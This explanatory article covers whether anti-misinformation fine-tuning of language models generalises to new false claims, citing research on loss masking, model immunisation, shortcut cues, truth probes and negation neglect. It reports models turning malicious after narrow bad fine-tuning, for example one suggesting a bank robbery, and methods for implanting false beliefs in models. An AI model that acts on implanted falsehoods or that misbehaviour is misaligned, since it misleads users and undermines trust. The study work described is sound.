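# Generalisation tests for anti-misinformation training: does a model that rejects trained falsehoods also reject new ones?

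## Anti-misinformation training and the question of transfer

Anti-misinformation training is meant to make a language model less likely to repeat or endorse false claims. Developers collect claims that fact-checkers have debunked, pair each one with a correction, and train the model to answer the claim with the correction. If the training works, the model rejects the claims it was trained on. The question of transfer is whether it also rejects false claims that were not in the training, and a generalisation test is an experiment designed to answer that question.

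People invent falsehoods faster than fact-checkers can document them, so the practical value of anti-misinformation training depends almost entirely on transfer to falsehoods outside the training set.

### Fine-tuning on corrected falsehoods

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. The training procedure runs through a very large body of documents and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on prompts paired with the kind of response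 the developer wants. After enough of these examples, the same model replies that the capital is Paris.

Corrective fine-tuning trains a model on prompts that contain false claims and responses that reject or correct them. For example, a prompt might contain the claim "COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips." The response opens with the label "This is false" and then gives the correction, for instance that the mRNA vaccines consist of mRNA, lipids, salts and sugar and have no electronic parts. The label belongs in the response because a user who later repeats the myth will not mark it as false. If the prompt always included the label, the model could learn to rely on it without learning to label false claims itself.

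Which of these tokens the model learns from is a separate decision. Developers usually mask the prompt, which means that the model reads it but that its tokens count for nothing in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an example of T tokens the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), with t running from 1 to T,

where θ stands for the parameters, yₜ for the token at position t, and mₜ for the mask: 1 on response tokens, 0 on prompt tokens. Apart from the mask, this is the loss of pretraining. If a developer sets every mₜ to 1, the model trains on the prompt as well, and here the prompt is the falsehood. Each pass then makes the model a little more likely to produce the sentence about microchips itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general warning of this sort, that loss on prompt tokens can make a model memorise prompts when it should be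 learning to respond to them.

Masking is optional. Raschka, who writes about how to build language models, considers it reasonable to compute loss on the full sequence when the model should be able to generate every part of it, as with plain documents or both sides of a conversation. A debunked myth hardly meets that condition. But masking doesn't keep the myth out of the trained tokens entirely, because a correction that quotes the myth before refuting it repeats the myth's words in the response.

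### Model immunisation

In the position paper *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, written for the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) propose a version of corrective fine-tuning that they call model immunisation. They mix a small share of labelled falsehoods into truthful training data and compare this to a vaccine, which trains the immune system on a weakened pathogen.

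Psychologists had already applied the same comparison to people. DesPardes' *You Won't Believe This*, an article on the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, describes psychological inoculation as warning people that someone may try to manipulate them, then showing them the misinformation in a form too weak to convince. In 2022 van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and others tested five short videos on manipulation techniques, including scapegoating, false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language. According to Baugh, in a newsletter on combating misinformation, the share of viewers who could correctly identify a technique rose by 5 percentage points on average. The effect is modest, but the study is a relevant precedent because the videos taught people to recognise techniques without addressing particular claims.

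The inoculation analogy fits models less well than it fits people. A viewer hears an explanation of the trick, whereas a model gets pairs of claims and corrections and has to infer what they have in common. The training pairs also present the falsehoods at full strength, so only the accompanying labels and corrections make the dose "weak".

Raza and colleagues set out four design choices: dosage, labelling, quarantine and diversity. Dosage is the share of corrected falsehoods in the training data, which they put at 5 to 10% of tokens. In a training set of one million tokens, a 5% dose comes to 50,000 tokens, or 500 examples if a claim and its correction take up 100 tokens together. The truthful remainder matters as much as the dose, because a model that trained on nothing but corrections could lower its loss by opening every reply with "This is false". (In an earlier pilot the group had the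 proportions the other way round: 500 corrected falsehoods made up the main training set, with a small amount of truthful question answering mixed in.)

Labelling means that every falsehood used in training is explicitly marked as false and comes with a correction, which the group drew from fact-checkers' explanations. A model may still fail to register the label, as *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found with documents that flag a claim as false. Quarantine keeps the falsehoods in a separate store, where fact-checkers verify them before any go into training. This is meant to stop unlabelled copies from leaking into the ordinary data, but a well-kept quarantine also gives testers a record of exactly which falsehoods the model trained on. Without such a record, nobody can say with confidence that a test claim is new.

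The diversity of the training falsehoods, meaning their spread over subjects and styles, bears most directly on transfer. Raza and colleagues' corpus of 1,847 false claims covers politics, health and science. The political claims are statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false or "pants on fire"; the others come from lists of COVID-19 myths and from sites such as Health Feedback, Snopes and AFP Fact Check. The researchers report that with this training the rejection rate, the share of false claims that a model rejects or corrects, rose by an average of 30 points across four model families.

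Several other defences against misinformation are easy to confuse with anti-misinformation training. Data filtering removes falsehoods from the training data, so the model is not trained to answer them. Detection after generation uses a separate checker to block or amend the finished reply and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Inoculation prompting uses the same metaphor but nearly the reverse design. Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko recommend it for medical models in a 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, quoted in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The developer fine-tunes the model on false health claims under a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) that tells it to produce misinformation, hoping that it will be more truthful once the instruction is removed. The model therefore learns to respond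 with the false claim, whereas corrective fine-tuning puts the claim in the prompt and trains the model on the rebuttal. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that, in four settings, asking for an unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much of it the model learned. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case in which models trained on insecure code under such a prompt still misbehaved later under some benign system prompts.

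### Patterns and propositions

In their immunisation proposal, Raza and colleagues argue that models reproduce misinformation not only because they have memorised false facts, but also because they have learned the linguistic patterns that make falsehoods persuasive. They therefore propose that training should target these patterns. If they are right, a model trained on a few thousand examples could learn to reject falsehoods that nobody has thought of yet.

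The patterns are rhetorical forms, meaning the ways a speaker presents a claim, as distinct from what the claim says. Van der Linden's work on people makes a similar distinction. *Written Evidence (CVX0016)*, van der Linden's joint submission to the UK Parliament on vaccine hesitancy, counts as misinformation both content that is false or misleading on the best scientific evidence and reliance on well-known propaganda tactics. The immunisation proposal lists six forms, and the microchip myth can be presented in any of them.

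| Rhetorical form | How it works | The microchip myth in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertion | Suggests the claim without committing to it | "Some specialists suspect that the vaccines may carry microchips." |
| False presupposition | Takes the claim for granted and asks about something else | "Which company makes the microchips in the COVID-19 vaccines?" |
| Fabricated citation | Leans on a source that does not exist | "A Zurich University study found a microchip in one vial out of ten." |
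| Emotive amplification | Puts alarm in the place of evidence | "You will be HORRIFIED by what they are injecting into your children!" |
| False balance | Gives a fringe view equal standing | "Most doctors deny that there are microchips, others disagree, and both deserve a hearing." |
| Temporal manipulation | Hints at a cause because one thing followed another | "Weeks after the vaccinations began, phones started picking up unknown devices." |

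Some of these sentences could be literally true, since some people do suspect microchips and phones do pick up unknown devices. The sentences mislead through what they imply, so a good correction has to make the implication explicit and address it.

A harder problem is that honest writers use most of the same forms. Scientists hedge because their evidence is uncertain, journalists report real disagreements, and doctors note that a symptom appeared shortly after a drug because the timing may matter. A hedge is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, and a model trained to treat hedges as a sign of falsehood would reject many sound medical claims. Fabricated citations, by contrast, are always a fault, but they look just like real ones, so a model can detect one only if it has, or can find, information showing that the study does not exist.

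### Six kinds of novelty

A high score on the trained claims is weak evidence of transfer. In Raza and colleagues' experiments, each model went through the corpus three times and could have memorised all 1,847 claims with a rejection for each, or learned to reject anything that looks like a test item. Either would produce a high score on the trained claims. Rejecting an unseen claim doesn't prove transfer either, because the model may already have known the claim was false. Before immunisation, the four model families in these experiments already rejected 46% of the false claims on average. A tester therefore needs to show a gain over the untrained model on new material, and material can be new in at least six ways.

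Suppose a model has been trained to reject the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. The smallest change a test can make is to reword the claim, for example as "The Covid jab leaves a tracking chip in your arm." A model that rejects this version has matched the claim's meaning, not just its wording, but the claim was still in its training data. A claim family is the set of all wordings, variants and close consequences of one underlying claim. Here it includes the suggestion that a chip reader can tell who has had the injection. Success within the family shows that what the model learned carries over to paraphrases.

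A new claim has to come from outside the family, such as "COVID-19 vaccines rewrite your DNA". This claim is held out, meaning that it appears in training neither verbatim nor reworded. Its topic and form are the same as before, but the fact that refutes it is different and isn't in the microchip correction. A model might also reject this claim only because it rejects anything unfavourable about vaccines. To check for this, a test can include unfavourable claims that are true. For example, Voices for Vaccines (2026), which publishes weekly corrections of vaccine rumours, reports that a US Department of Defense review found a small rise in myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination.

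A new-form test keeps the trained claim but changes how it is presented. For example, "Which company makes the microchips in the COVID-19 vaccines?" contains the trained falsehood but asks for a company name, and a model trained to reject the falsehood only as a plain assertion may try to provide one.

A new-topic test uses falsehoods outside health, such as "Officials hid tracking chips in the ballot papers to see how people voted." This claim is still close to the trained falsehood because both involve secret tracking. The old belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space with the naked eye is further away, since it involves no plot or villain. Two tests of "new topics" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

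A new event is one that happened after the model's training ended, such as the hearing in the claim "At last week's hearing the manufacturer admitted to the microchips." Without a search tool, the model cannot check what anyone admitted last week, so the best reply may be to reject the idea that vaccines contain microchips and leave the rest open. Real cases often mix old and new. In June 2026, Voices for Vaccines answered the claim that the childhood schedule includes 72 vaccines, which was circulating again because of an old, unsettled lawsuit. Because the claim itself was not new, a model with older training data could have dealt with most of it.

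In a new task, the model is not asked whether a claim is true. For example, a clinic might request a leaflet telling patients to keep their phones away from the injection site until the chip has paired. The model has to notice the falsehood while working on the leaflet and decline to build on it. Knowing the facts may not be enough. *When helpfulness backfires* examines similar medical requests, where an overemphasis on helpfulness can lead a model to comply with a nonsensical request even though it can recall the relevant facts. In other tasks the model should repeat the myth, such as when a teacher wants it summarised for a lesson on conspiracy theories.

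A tester can change the form or task while keeping the claim the same, but a new topic always brings a new claim, and a new event usually does. The model may therefore score low on questions about the ballot papers because it fails on unfamiliar claims of every kind, not because the topic is politics. The tester can check this by first asking it about vaccines and DNA.

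## What a model could learn from corrected falsehoods

After corrective fine-tuning, a model may reject every false claim in its training set for at least five different reasons. It may have memorised the claims. It may have learned to reject certain topics, or to reject urgent and conspiratorial wording. It may reject anything phrased as a claim. Or it may check each claim against its stored knowledge, which is what the developer wanted.

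The training loss doesn't help decide between them, because two models that give the same probabilities to the training responses have the same loss, even if they would treat other claims differently.

Training also puts little pressure on a model to replace a bad rule that already gives the right answers. Gradient training adjusts each parameter in small steps that lower the loss. If the model gives the right next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −log p, and the derivative with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. The size of this gradient is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once the model has learned any rule that makes "This is false" nearly certain, very little gradient remains to move it towards a better one.

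The correction is harder than the verdict to produce from surface cues. No model can predict "mRNA, lipids, salts and sugar" from an alarmist tone; it must have memorised that correction or learned what the vaccines contain. But a model could open with "This is false" by default and then generate the most plausible explanation it can, and a tester who counts only verdicts would not detect this.

### How training could reach each rule

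The simplest thing a model could learn is to memorise the rejection that goes with each claim. Training on each example makes that rejection more likely after that claim, and a model with billions of parameters can easily store a few thousand such pairs. Models tend to represent paraphrases similarly, so the model may also learn to reject other wordings of the same claim.

A model can learn to treat a topic as a cue for rejection when that topic appears in training mainly in false claims. If every mention of vaccines precedes a rejection, a small change that links vaccines to rejection lowers the loss on hundreds of examples at once. The gradients that strengthen this link add up across examples, whereas those tied to the details of each claim point in different directions. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained extensively on health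 misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, but they did not measure this.

A style cue can form in the same way. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, and many of those use alarming language. The truthful part of the immunisation data is 30,609 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia articles. In a mixture like this, capitals and phrases such as "they don't want you to know" would appear almost only before rejections. The designers partly intended the model to learn a style cue, since they want training to target the patterns of misinformation.

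The same training mixture could also teach a model to reject every statement, true or false. All the claims in the mixture are false, and all the truthful examples are questions, so a model can fit the data by answering questions and rejecting statements. No example penalises it for rejecting a true statement.

To use a knowledge check, the model needs an internal signal that already differs between true and false statements. Training would then only have to connect that signal to rejection, which could be a small change that helps with every claim the model knows to be false. Training claims that the model does not know to be false push training towards one of the other four rules, because the signal does not mark those claims as false.

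### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations predict different responses to claims outside the training set. The first four tests in the table below are on the trained topic, and the last one changes the topic but keeps the alarming style. "No change" means the model responds as it did before corrective fine-tuning.

| Explanation | Reworded trained claim | New false claim, same style | New false claim, neutral style | True claim, suspicious style | New false claim, new topic |
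|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Example* | "They put TRACKING CHIPS in the Covid jab!" | "The Covid jab REWRITES your DNA!" | "COVID-19 vaccines rewrite human DNA." | "The Pentagon's OWN review found heart inflammation after the jab!" | "They HID tracking chips in the ballot papers!" |
| Memorised claims | Rejects, if the match is by meaning | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Topic cue | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects wrongly | No change |
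| Style cue | Rejects, if the style survives | Rejects | No change | Rejects wrongly | Rejects |
| Blanket rejection | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects wrongly | Rejects |
| Knowledge check | Rejects, if it knows the facts | Rejects, if it knows the facts | Rejects, if it knows the facts | Accepts, if it knows the facts | Rejects, if it knows the facts |

A gain on either DNA claim counts against pure memorisation. The two versions of that claim state the same falsehood, so comparing them isolates the effect of style. The ballot-paper claim separates a topic cue from the other general rules. Blanket rejection and a knowledge check would both lead a model to reject every false claim it has the facts to judge, so a tester needs true claims to tell them apart. Raza and colleagues measured rejection on 200 held-out claims, all false. Their 30-point gain is evidence against pure memorisation,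 but blanket rejection could have produced it as easily as a knowledge check.

A model that rejects new falsehoods "of the same style" as those it was trained on may have learned to check facts, or it may only have learned to recognise the style. A test result changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. If the model was certain to reject the claims under both explanations, that ratio is 1, and even 200 rejections leave the odds unchanged.

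Testers can separate the effects of style and truth by varying them independently, using true claims that match the false ones in other respects. In an invented example, a model rejects 90% of alarming false claims, 60% of neutral false claims, 40% of alarming true claims and 10% of neutral true claims. Alarming wording adds 30 percentage points whether the claim is true or false, and falsity adds 50 in either style, so the model responds to both. Running the same four tests on the model before its anti-misinformation training shows how much of each effect was already there.

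### Shortcuts in fact-checking and fake-news detection

Researchers have long documented such shortcuts in automated fact-checking. FEVER is a dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and a system has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same label, and came within 8 percentage points of a leading system that had the evidence.

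Many claims could be classified from their wording alone. Annotators had written false claims by altering true ones, often by negating them, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set were in refuted claims. To see how much world knowledge mattered, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with pretrained word representations and once with random ones. The pretrained version scored 57.3% and the random one 54.1%, so most of the pretrained version's advantage over guessing came from patterns in the dataset.

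The researchers then wrote a counterpart to each of 239 claim-evidence pairs. For example, they changed "Tim Roth is an English actor" to "Tim Roth is an American actor" and altered the evidence to match. Pairing each of the two claims with each of the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a system can't tell from the claim alone which label is correct. Three systems that had scored 81 to 86% on ordinary supported and refuted pairs scored only 56 to 59% on the new ones, where guessing yields 50%, so they were making little use of the evidence.

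Real claims, like FEVER's artificial ones, can contain cues to their labels. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on two collections of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, a model trained on claims alone beat one that also received an accompanying sentence. That sentence was not proper evidence, so the result is less striking than it sounds. It is still relevant to the immunisation experiments, because their political claims came from LIAR, which Liar-Plus extends. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a setting on the AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset in which the claim alone was more useful than the claim with retrieved evidence. The cause could be a shortcut, stored knowledge or poor retrieval.

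Benchmarks for language models have the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested how well six surface features, such as word count, separate right from wrong answers. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HaluEval QA, a hallucination benchmark, surface features alone reached 0.973. They also helped identify right answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though much less. Raza and colleagues report a 12-point gain on TruthfulQA. Because its items are questions, the gain is some evidence that the model did not just learn to reject statements. However, it is weaker evidence that the model checks claims against its knowledge than the same gain would be on a benchmark without these surface cues.

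*Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested how style affects fake-news detectors by having a language model rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. All 13 detectors did worse on all three datasets, with F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) falling by 3 to 38 points. The largest drop was for Llama 2 13B, which was prompted but not trained for the task.

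In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three untuned models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which also appear in the immunisation experiments. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B judged 87% of the original articles correctly but only 37% after the most damaging publisher-style rewrite. In a separate comparison of tones, neutral rewrites did little harm, while sensational or emotional ones cut accuracy to between 58 and 83% of its original value. Models may therefore already use style as a cue before corrective training starts, and the training could strengthen that reliance. However, the sensational text may have been unfamiliar enough to disrupt any task, and Singh and colleagues do not report whether the errors were mostly true articles called fake.

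Training can create such a dependence. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) arranged data so that a feature went with falsehood in training and with truth in testing. When the feature was simple or complex vocabulary, the average accuracy of DeBERTa, a small language model with a trained classifier on top, fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. A score that far below chance means the classifier had followed the vocabulary and largely ignored the content. Llama 3, which was only prompted, fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because Llama 3's accuracy was already low, and the untuned models in Singh and colleagues' study started higher and fell a long way.

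The best recent evidence that models use topic as a cue comes from true articles. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) found that GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9% of real celebrity stories as fake, against 12.1% of real hard news from the same collection. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a similar gap, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did not. Style does not seem to be the main reason. When Lai had 50 celebrity stories rewritten as hard news, DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. Topic may not be the only cause. In about a third of the 85 errors Lai examined, the model's rationale treated claims about private life as unverifiable, so a model may reject claims it cannot check as well as those it identifies as false.

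### Do models represent truth in general?

A knowledge check is plausible only if models have something general to check against. Researchers look for it with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a statement. A linear probe has the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, μ is the average of h over the probe's training statements, w is the direction that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. If a direction learned from statements about geography also separates true from false statements about medicine, the model represents truth in a partly shared way.

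Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others but failed (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a general direction exists. But pushing the activations along that direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while directions specific to a domain improved them. The model may therefore not use the general direction much when it answers. Corrective training might increase that use, though these experiments did not test it.

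Negation is a useful check on whether a probe has found truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified almost all statements of the first kind correctly and almost all of the second kind incorrectly. From the middle layers on, they classified both kinds well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had proposed that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, and these results show that it also depends on the layer. They suggest a simple test for corrective training, which is whether the model accepts true negations such as "COVID-19 vaccines do not contain microchips". A model that rejects this statement has not learned to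 check facts.

A truth signal can be real but fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. The separation between true and false statements weakened as the text became less like ordinary training text. They retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the weakening can't be explained by probes having seen only clean text. A model could therefore fail a knowledge check on an oddly worded claim that it would reject in plain English, and this would not prove that it had merely memorised.

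The signal also depends on what the model knows. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its internal signal of whether an answer is right depends more on patterns in the answer itself. The study covered only models' own answers, but if the same holds for users' claims, a model may check familiar falsehoods against facts it knows and judge obscure ones by their wording. Averaging test results over both kinds would hide any such difference.

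### When narrow training spreads

Probes show only what training could use. Experiments in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour in many other areas give more direct evidence of what it will use. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single domain, such as health, law or car maintenance, with 6,000 user queries per domain. The models then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. One model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers to the same queries did not change in this way.

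Wang and colleagues traced the effect to internal features that they interpret as personas, especially a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a shared set of persona directions that was present before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains made the misalignment broader. This fits the advice to use diverse falsehoods in corrective training, although the bad data taught the opposite behaviour.

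These results make it more plausible that a few thousand corrections could change how a model treats falsehoods in general. If the model already has a general disposition, training it to use that disposition may be easier than teaching it each case separately. But the experiments measured malice, not factual accuracy, and a model can be wrong about vaccines without being malicious. Training on correct answers did no harm, but this doesn't show that truthfulness spreads, because GPT-4o had almost no malice to begin with and the test could hardly have shown an improvement.

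A model could also learn the wrong persona. After seeing thousands of rebuttals, it might adopt the role of a habitual debunker, much as the models trained on bad advice seem to have adopted a toxic one. No experiment here tests this. Such a model would reject new falsehoods in every topic and style, but it would also reject the Pentagon's myocarditis finding.

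## When text labelled false is learned as true

Rejection can carry over to new falsehoods only if the model has learned that the training claims are false. But when Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned language models on documents that explicitly warned that a claim was false, the models answered questions as if it were true. The researchers call this negation neglect.

### The experiments with labelled documents

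Mayne and colleagues made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents that treated it as fact. They added several sentences before and after each document stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. In a stricter version, they also put a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each claim.

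The belief rate is the share of a model's answers that treat a claim as true. The model answered 50 questions about each claim. These were of four types, including open-ended questions, fill-in-the-gap sentences, and questions that tested whether the model was merely repeating the claim.

| What the model trained on | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 2.5% |
| Documents that assert the claim | 92.4% |
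| The same documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Documents that also give the true account | 39.9% |
| Documents that negate the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The first three figures are averages over the six claims for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model. The warnings lowered belief by less than 4 percentage points, and the stricter version did little better. When the model read the same documents in its prompt, without training on them, its belief rate was only 15.3%, so it had little difficulty understanding the warnings. Negation neglect occurred in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

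The 39.9% figure is the most worrying for anti-misinformation training, because that training also pairs a label with a correction. Corrections such as telling the model that the American sprinter Noah Lyles won the race helped a great deal but left many answers wrong, especially for the more plausible claims.

Negation within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better. The 7% belief rate was for an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who the documents said was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked openly, but still wrote "dentist" when completing a sentence about his job, because the documents had taught it to associate his name with the word. When Mayne and colleagues excluded words related to dentistry from the loss, the belief rate fell to 1.6%.

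The researchers also tried four other qualifiers, including a fiction label and a statement that the claim had a 3% chance of being true, but none helped. With each, the belief rate of a smaller Qwen model rose from 12% to above 97%. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found much the same in Qwen3-8B, using some of the same documents and some new ones. After training on documents with such annotations, the model identified the content as fictional in only about 9% of its answers.

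### Why the warnings fail

Fine-tuning on a whole document makes every token in it more likely, given the tokens before it. In an article about Sheeran's training and victory, many tokens are easier to predict if the model treats the victory as real. The warnings are a small part of the text, and the model can learn to reproduce them without applying them to the rest. Penman suggests that the warnings being so much shorter than the rest of the article may contribute to the effect. This is unlikely to be the whole cause, because belief rose to a similar level when denials surrounded every mention of the claim.

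Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the model treats a claim as true, even when treating it as false would fit the documents equally well. They trained a model on documents about an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to produce the documents while denying the eruption in conversation. Its loss on unseen documents was 1.12, the same as for a model trained without the answers, so it did not need to treat the claim as true to fit the documents. When the researchers continued training on the documents alone, belief in the eruption quickly rose. They do not explain why training favours treating the claim as true.

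A model that has learned to reject a myth may stop rejecting it if later training data repeats the myth, even with warnings attached. A tester should therefore repeat the test after further fine-tuning.

It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond these experiments. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. Some readers have suggested online that full fine-tuning or a lower learning rate might remove the effect. Changing the size of the added matrices made no difference, but full fine-tuning, which can change all the parameters, could still give a different result.

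Another informal objection is that models treat Harry Potter as fictional, although nothing in the novels labels him that way. The researchers reply that pretraining also includes many texts that discuss him as a character in a book. They recall a run, not reported in the paper, in which half the documents asserted a claim and the other half negated it within the sentence itself. Belief in the more implausible claims was near zero after training. Famous myths may therefore be safer to train on than invented ones, because pretraining already includes many rebuttals of them, while obscure but plausible myths would be the riskiest.

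Retracted scientific papers are a natural case of text labelled false. In rough early checks by Mayne's group, some models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about its subject, but could report the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the training data may have included copies without the retraction notice. In another informal experiment, on a single claim, attributing the text to a known fiction author reduced belief in the claim more than a plain denial did, but the experimenter later said much of the difference was due to phrasing.

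### Training on the claim or on the reply

The risk that corrective fine-tuning teaches a model the false claim depends on which tokens are used to compute the loss. Mayne and colleagues trained on the text of the claim, whereas corrective fine-tuning with a masked prompt trains only on the reply. The reply can also state the correction in the form that models learn best, for example "COVID-19 vaccines do not contain microchips."

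If the developer leaves the prompt unmasked, the model trains on the claim before the label, which comes later in the reply. That makes the example worse in one way than the annotated documents, where a warning came first. But the claim appears in a user's message, so the model may learn that users say such things without learning that they are true. The example is also short, and a direct correction follows the claim. Mayne and colleagues' results don't show the net effect of these differences.

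They report one small experiment, also not in the paper, that favours putting the claim in the prompt. They added a paragraph describing the claim to the user's message and masked that paragraph, but still trained the model to produce a full document asserting the claim. The model did not come to believe the claim at all, probably because it could predict the document's claims from the prompt, which left little gradient to store them in the parameters.

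The replies, not the masking of the claim, teach the model how to treat claims in future prompts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar layout for the opposite purpose. They placed a false fact in a masked part of the prompt and trained the model on documents that took it for granted, with up to 10,000 different facts. The model then went along with new false facts placed in the same part of the prompt. On simple questions, it treated them as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9% before training. The test was not hard, because the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Even so, it shows that training on replies can teach a model a general way of treating claims in its prompt, a possibility that corrective fine-tuning also relies on.

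Published methods differ in whether false text counts towards the loss. *Do I Really Know? (2026)* trains a model to verify its own answers, using examples in which some answers contain hallucinations. In one variant, the hallucinated passages stay in the context but are excluded from the loss, so the model learns to respond to false text without learning to write it. A developer could likewise exclude the quoted myth from the loss when training on corrections that quote a myth before refuting it.

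In-context distillation, one of the methods Penman tested, trains a model on both documents and replies. One copy of the model receives a document with a note marking it as fictional, then answers questions about it. A second copy trains on the document without the note and also learns to match those answers. On two of Mayne and colleagues' claims, the second copy identified the content as fictional in 95% and 100% of its answers, compared with 22% and 0% for a model trained on the annotated documents alone. Training on the replies was evidently more effective than training on the annotations. But the second copy had practised answering questions about the same subjects, so these scores don't show how deeply it had learned that the content was fictional.

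Penman's own method needs no replies after setup. An additional network, trained in advance on such replies, alters the gradients while the model trains on unlabelled documents. With this method, the model identified the content as fictional in about 91% of answers. The evidence comes from one researcher's work on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

Raza and colleagues' immunisation experiments are harder to classify, because the researchers do not state which tokens the loss covers. Their examples pair a claim with a reply that labels and corrects it, which suggests training on the reply. The 2025 version of *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* answers the worry that false data will poison the model by saying that the labels ensure it does not take the falsehoods as true. Negation neglect shows that labels alone cannot ensure this. Raza and colleagues also write that the loss penalises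 the model for reproducing or agreeing with the false claim. The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no such penalty, and if it covers the claim's tokens, it rewards the model for reproducing the claim.

Rejection rates rose, so their models probably did not come to believe the falsehoods wholesale. But the models could have learned to reject a claim when a user states it while still relying on it elsewhere, just as the model that denied Holloway was a dentist still filled in the word "dentist".

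### Checking that a correction has been absorbed

Researchers who deliberately implant false facts face a similar measurement problem, since a model may repeat an implanted fact without otherwise using it. In *Believe It or Not*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three tests of what they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the parameters, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

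The first test is whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The second is whether the model still accepts the claim when challenged. They told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third is whether the model's activations represent the claim in the same way as true statements.

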